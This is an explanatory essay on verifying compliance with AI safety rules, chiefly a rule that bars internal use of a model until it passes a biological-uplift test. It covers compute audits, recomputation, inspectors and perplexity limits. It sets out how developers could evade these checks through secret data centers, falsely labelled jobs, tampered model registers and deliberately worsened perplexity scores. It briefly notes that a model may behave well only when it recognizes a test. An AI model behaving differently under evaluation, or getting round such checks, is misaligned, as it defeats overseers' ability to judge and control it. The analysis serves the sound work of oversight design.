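How well these methods work depends partly on how the parties write the rule. A promise to file a model's hash with an auditor ten days before using the model is easy to check, because it leaves a hash and two dates to compare. The test rule is harder to check. In its broad form, it forbids a developer from using any model, even internally, until the model has passed test Y.

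The words "even internally" matter because developers use new models themselves before releasing them. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's data to compare Anthropic's internal and public models on the company's own index of ability. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models averaged about five points higher. Brinton would let developers use only publicly released models for their own research, which would at least make the list of permitted models public.

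Suppose that in test Y, developers simulate a biological attack using a method described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose also that a model passes if it raises the rate by less than 10 percentage points.

### Four claims in one rule

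A verifier has to confirm four separate things:

1. The developer tested this model. A result exists for this exact version, dated before anyone used it for other work.
2. The developer ran the test properly. It recruited real novices, reported every run and hadn't trained the model on the answers.
3. The model in use is the one that passed.
4. The developer isn't using any other model.

A hash largely establishes which model the developer tested and when. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the forum user annawang (2026), proposes a rule under which a developer would file the hash of each checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because short tests can miss some problems in more capable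 models, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

This rule is easier to check than the test rule because the verifier doesn't need to know how the test went. That also makes it weaker, because a developer could comply by waiting ten days and then using a model that had done badly on the test.

Even a waiting period requires the verifier to look for other models. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), auditors checking a similar delay would have to account for all of the company's computers and confirm that none of its internal jobs runs a restricted model. They would also have to confirm that the company isn't bringing in research done by models it serves to outsiders or by a competitor's models.

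### Six kinds of evidence side by side

The table below covers a mistake and a hidden violation. In the mistake, an engineer slightly retrains a model that passed the test and puts the new version into use without repeating the test. In the hidden violation, managers give researchers an untested model and record its work as something else.

| Evidence | The developer complies | It breaks the rule by mistake | It breaks the rule and hides it |
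|---|---|---|---|
| System documentation | Versions, test dates and first uses agree | The file describes the old version, or its dates conflict | A consistent file that omits the untested model |
| Risk assessment | Reasons for accepting the test result | Sound reasoning about the wrong version | A persuasive case about a different model |
| Audit | Every sampled model has a result | A missing result, if the sample includes the new version | A clean sample, unless the auditor finds a record that nobody altered |
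| Resident assessor | Daily work fits the records | Staff notice the error and talk about it | Refused requests, unexplained jobs or a worried employee |
| Computer measurement | Recomputed replies match approved models | A mismatch | A mismatch on monitored chips, nothing if the model runs elsewhere |
| Inspection with intelligence | Sites and chips match the declaration | Usually nothing, since the site and chips are declared | Unexplained chips or power use, or a source who knows |

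Documents are more useful against mistakes than against concealment, because after a mistake nobody has edited the files to make them agree. Inspectors are more useful against concealment, since they can find a secret building but would probably not notice anything wrong with the engineer's server. Risk assessments are among the weakest evidence that a developer complied, but they are the only documents in the table that explain why anyone thought a pass was good enough.

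### How much a clean result should reassure

The next table gives an invented likelihood ratio for a clean result from each kind of evidence. A ratio of 1.00 means the result is uninformative, and a ratio near zero means the result is very reassuring. The table splits hidden violations by where the model runs because location affects the ratios so much.

| Evidence (illustrative ratios) | Mistake | Hidden on known computers | Hidden in a secret data center |
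|---|---|---|---|
| System documentation | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Risk assessment | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Audit | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Resident assessor | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Computer measurement | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Inspection with intelligence | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

Suppose the verifier initially sees a 20% chance that the developer is hiding a violation, equally likely to be on known computers or in a secret data center. A clean result from computer measurement alone lowers that chance to about 12%, nearly all of it from the possible secret data center. A clean result from inspection and intelligence alone lowers it to about 13%. If both results are clean and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 5%.

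The even split assumes that the cheat doesn't react to the measuring equipment. A cheat who knows about the equipment will probably use a secret data center, which a clean measurement can't rule out. Installing the equipment can therefore make inspectors and intelligence more important.

Suppose recomputation fails for 2% of compliant developers, 98% of those who made a mistake and 95% of those hiding a violation on known computers. A failure is then strong evidence that something is wrong, but almost no evidence about whether it was deliberate. To judge intent, the verifier needs people who can read the surrounding records and question staff. If an engineer made an honest mistake, their messages and work schedule should fit that explanation. A false label on the job, written before anyone asked about it, would suggest concealment.

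### What falls between the methods

No single method covers the whole rule. Recomputation provides good evidence that the model in use is the one that passed, but not that the developer tested it properly. Network taps could record every message between the novices and the model without revealing whether the novices were actually trained biologists or had hardly tried. A resident assessor could watch the test, but would have to examine the training data to learn whether the model had already seen the answers.

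To rule out other models, the verifier also needs a reliable account of the developer's computers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could provide one. The company would log the user, chip type and time for each job, and details of the models or data involved. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish a report that breaks down its computing, and an outside auditor would verify the breakdown. The report would also describe about 30 projects picked at random from those the company says don't make its models more capable, with each project's chance of being picked proportional to the computing it uses. If 1% of these projects' computing secretly went to an untested model, a sample of 30 would include that model only 26% of the time.

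Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version would withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is small enough for the rule they have in mind, which in their example would cut the share of computing spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%. The test rule needs a much smaller error, because at a company with a million chips, 6% of the computing is 60,000 chips, far more than anyone needs to run an untested model.

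### When several checks fail together

Amodo, which builds some of the measuring equipment, recommends combining it with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. As with the technical checks alone, combining methods helps much less if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose measurement misses 5% of violations on known computers, a resident assessor misses 35% and an auditor misses 60%. If they fail independently, the three together miss about 1%.

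But all three might compare what they find with the same register of approved models. If an insider adds the untested model's hash to the register, recomputation reports a match, the assessor sees an approved model at work, and the auditor finds the entry. Suppose this happens in 4% of violations and the three fail independently in the rest. Then

chance that all three miss = 0.04 + 0.96 × (0.01 ÷ 0.96) × (0.31 ÷ 0.96) × (0.56 ÷ 0.96) ≈ 4.2%

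The fractions keep each method's overall miss rate at 5%, 35% and 60%. Adding the assessor and the auditor reduces misses from 5% to only 4.2%, not to 1%. Hiring a second auditor would barely help, but giving the register to someone outside the company would help.

Methods can also fail together for less obvious reasons. If every method starts from the developer's own list of chips, none will examine a chip missing from that list. If the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the test report, the risk assessment and the auditor's reading of both will all be wrong, even if everyone involved was honest.

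### What measurement cannot show

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that others can verify a developer's compliance with safety evaluations now or in the near future, but a developer can comply with a poor evaluation.

Suppose novices in the simulated attack succeed 10% of the time without the model and 25% with it. The true increase is 15 points, which is above the 10-point limit, so the model should fail. With 20 novices in each group, it has about a 26% chance of scoring below the limit by luck. With 200 in each group, the chance is about 8%. In either case, perfect measuring equipment would confirm that the tested model was the one in use, but it couldn't show that 20 people were too few or that the simulation left out the step where a model would help most.

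Using the same model in testing and deployment doesn't guarantee the same behavior. The draft design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* could partly address this by also checking that developers use only approved scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A developer then couldn't test a model without internet access and quietly connect it afterward. But a model can still behave differently because it recognizes a test, or because real users ask it to do things that no tester tried.

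Finally, somebody has to decide that an increase of less than 10 points is acceptable. A rule could address that judgment directly by requiring a safety case, which is an argument that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. Development would stop whenever outside auditors found the argument unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and could approve a dangerous model.

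A waiting period is easy to verify but shows little about safety, while a safety case addresses safety directly but gives a verifier little basis for deciding whether it is good enough. The test rule is a compromise whose value depends on the quality of the test. One sensible approach is to verify compliance with the test rule strictly and have independent experts revise the test regularly, since they can disagree about the test without weakening the evidence about which model passed it.

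### Approved models only, or permitted training too

One current dispute is whether verifiers should check only that chips run approved models, or also check training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which aims to establish that monitored chips run only permitted models, from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Inference-only verification could support a pause on all training. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

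The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends a deal called Plan A between the United States, China and other countries to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would first declare their computing infrastructure and then pause all new training, probably with the help of inference-only verification. Verified training would come later.

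Starting with inference makes technical sense. An approved model doesn't change while it answers questions, so a verifier can recompute one reply without knowing about earlier ones. Training changes the model at every step, so rechecking part of a run requires the model's state at that point and the data that came next. Enforcing a limit on the whole run requires adding up work done over months. The list of approved models also stays fixed during a pause, so each model needs testing only once unless the test changes.

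Lui sees some use in inference-only verification but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. The test rule illustrates one reason for that caution. A developer whose model fails the test has to repair it, usually by training it further. A system that can't distinguish permitted repairs from prohibited training has to forbid both or allow both.

Inference and training also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and Dean and Larsen count the computing for those attempts as inference. An approved model on monitored chips could therefore produce training data for a smaller, secret cluster, and every reply would still match when a verifier recomputed it.

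A pause also leaves the chips in place. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) cites Tom Davidson's criticism that this unused capacity is "dry tinder", because developers could quickly switch a large stock of chips back to research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen suggests that a version of the plan that limited chips instead of algorithms might address this and be easier to enforce.

For the period after the pause, Plan A relies on openness as well as measurement. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that everyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, and outsiders could run the same experiments. This would help with the question that recomputation can't answer, because a rival who doubted test Y could repeat it or devise a better one. But it would also expose most of the secrets that the sealed rooms and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to protect. Someone must also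 decide what to do with the information. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. For example, a verifier can confirm that every chip runs a model from the approved list, but the parties still need a way to agree on the list.

None of this equipment is ready for a treaty today. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville, 2026) expects that a pause agreed now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers run again. If the only alternative is a complete shutdown, inference-only verification is the natural first goal. But for a lasting test rule, the parties would need some ability to verify training before the first model failed a test.

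### A limit based on perplexity

The other dispute is about how to write a checkable limit on how capable AI may become. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on such limits and pass each one only with adequate safeguards. The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. For each token, the tester records the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

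loss = average of −ln(probability), and perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%, its loss is 0.84 and its perplexity is 2.3, meaning that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once this loss reached about 0.76.

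Perplexity is attractive to a verifier because it is a single number. In principle, the sealed room described earlier could run a model on a text the developer had never seen and release only the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared text for testing every company's models. They also think perplexity is harder to game than a safety case.

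A limit that forbids models from predicting text too well can still be gamed, because a developer could worsen a model's score without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a subtler version could work. If a developer made its model assign a 55 times lower probability to 1% of the correct tokens, the loss would rise by about 0.04, roughly a sixth of the improvement from 0.99 to 0.76. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see whether it was hiding its ability. They might also disagree about what counts as gaming, since a company could have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens.

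In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but argues that a limit based on it would be easy to game and would ignore reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that perplexity measures. By Kaplan's figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. That gap in scores is about three times the average gap Brinton found between Anthropic's internal and public models. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

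OpenAI's history supports much of this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level might have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that, at the same perplexity, publicly downloadable models still improve 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

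Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems, including advances made after the first stage of training and the difficulty of comparing companies. He proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit as a first standard that others could improve, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They also want limits on new training methods, because companies could otherwise keep discovering better methods during the slowdown and use them all at once when it ended, or a rival could steal them.

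A perplexity limit would also bring back the problem of verifying training. The score comes from an early version of the model, before reinforcement learning, while customers and staff use a later one. A developer could submit a weak early version for measurement and build its product from a stronger one. To rule this out, a verifier would have to trace the training from the measured version to the one in use. Kaplan mentions evaluators placed inside companies, who might be able to do some of this, but according to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.
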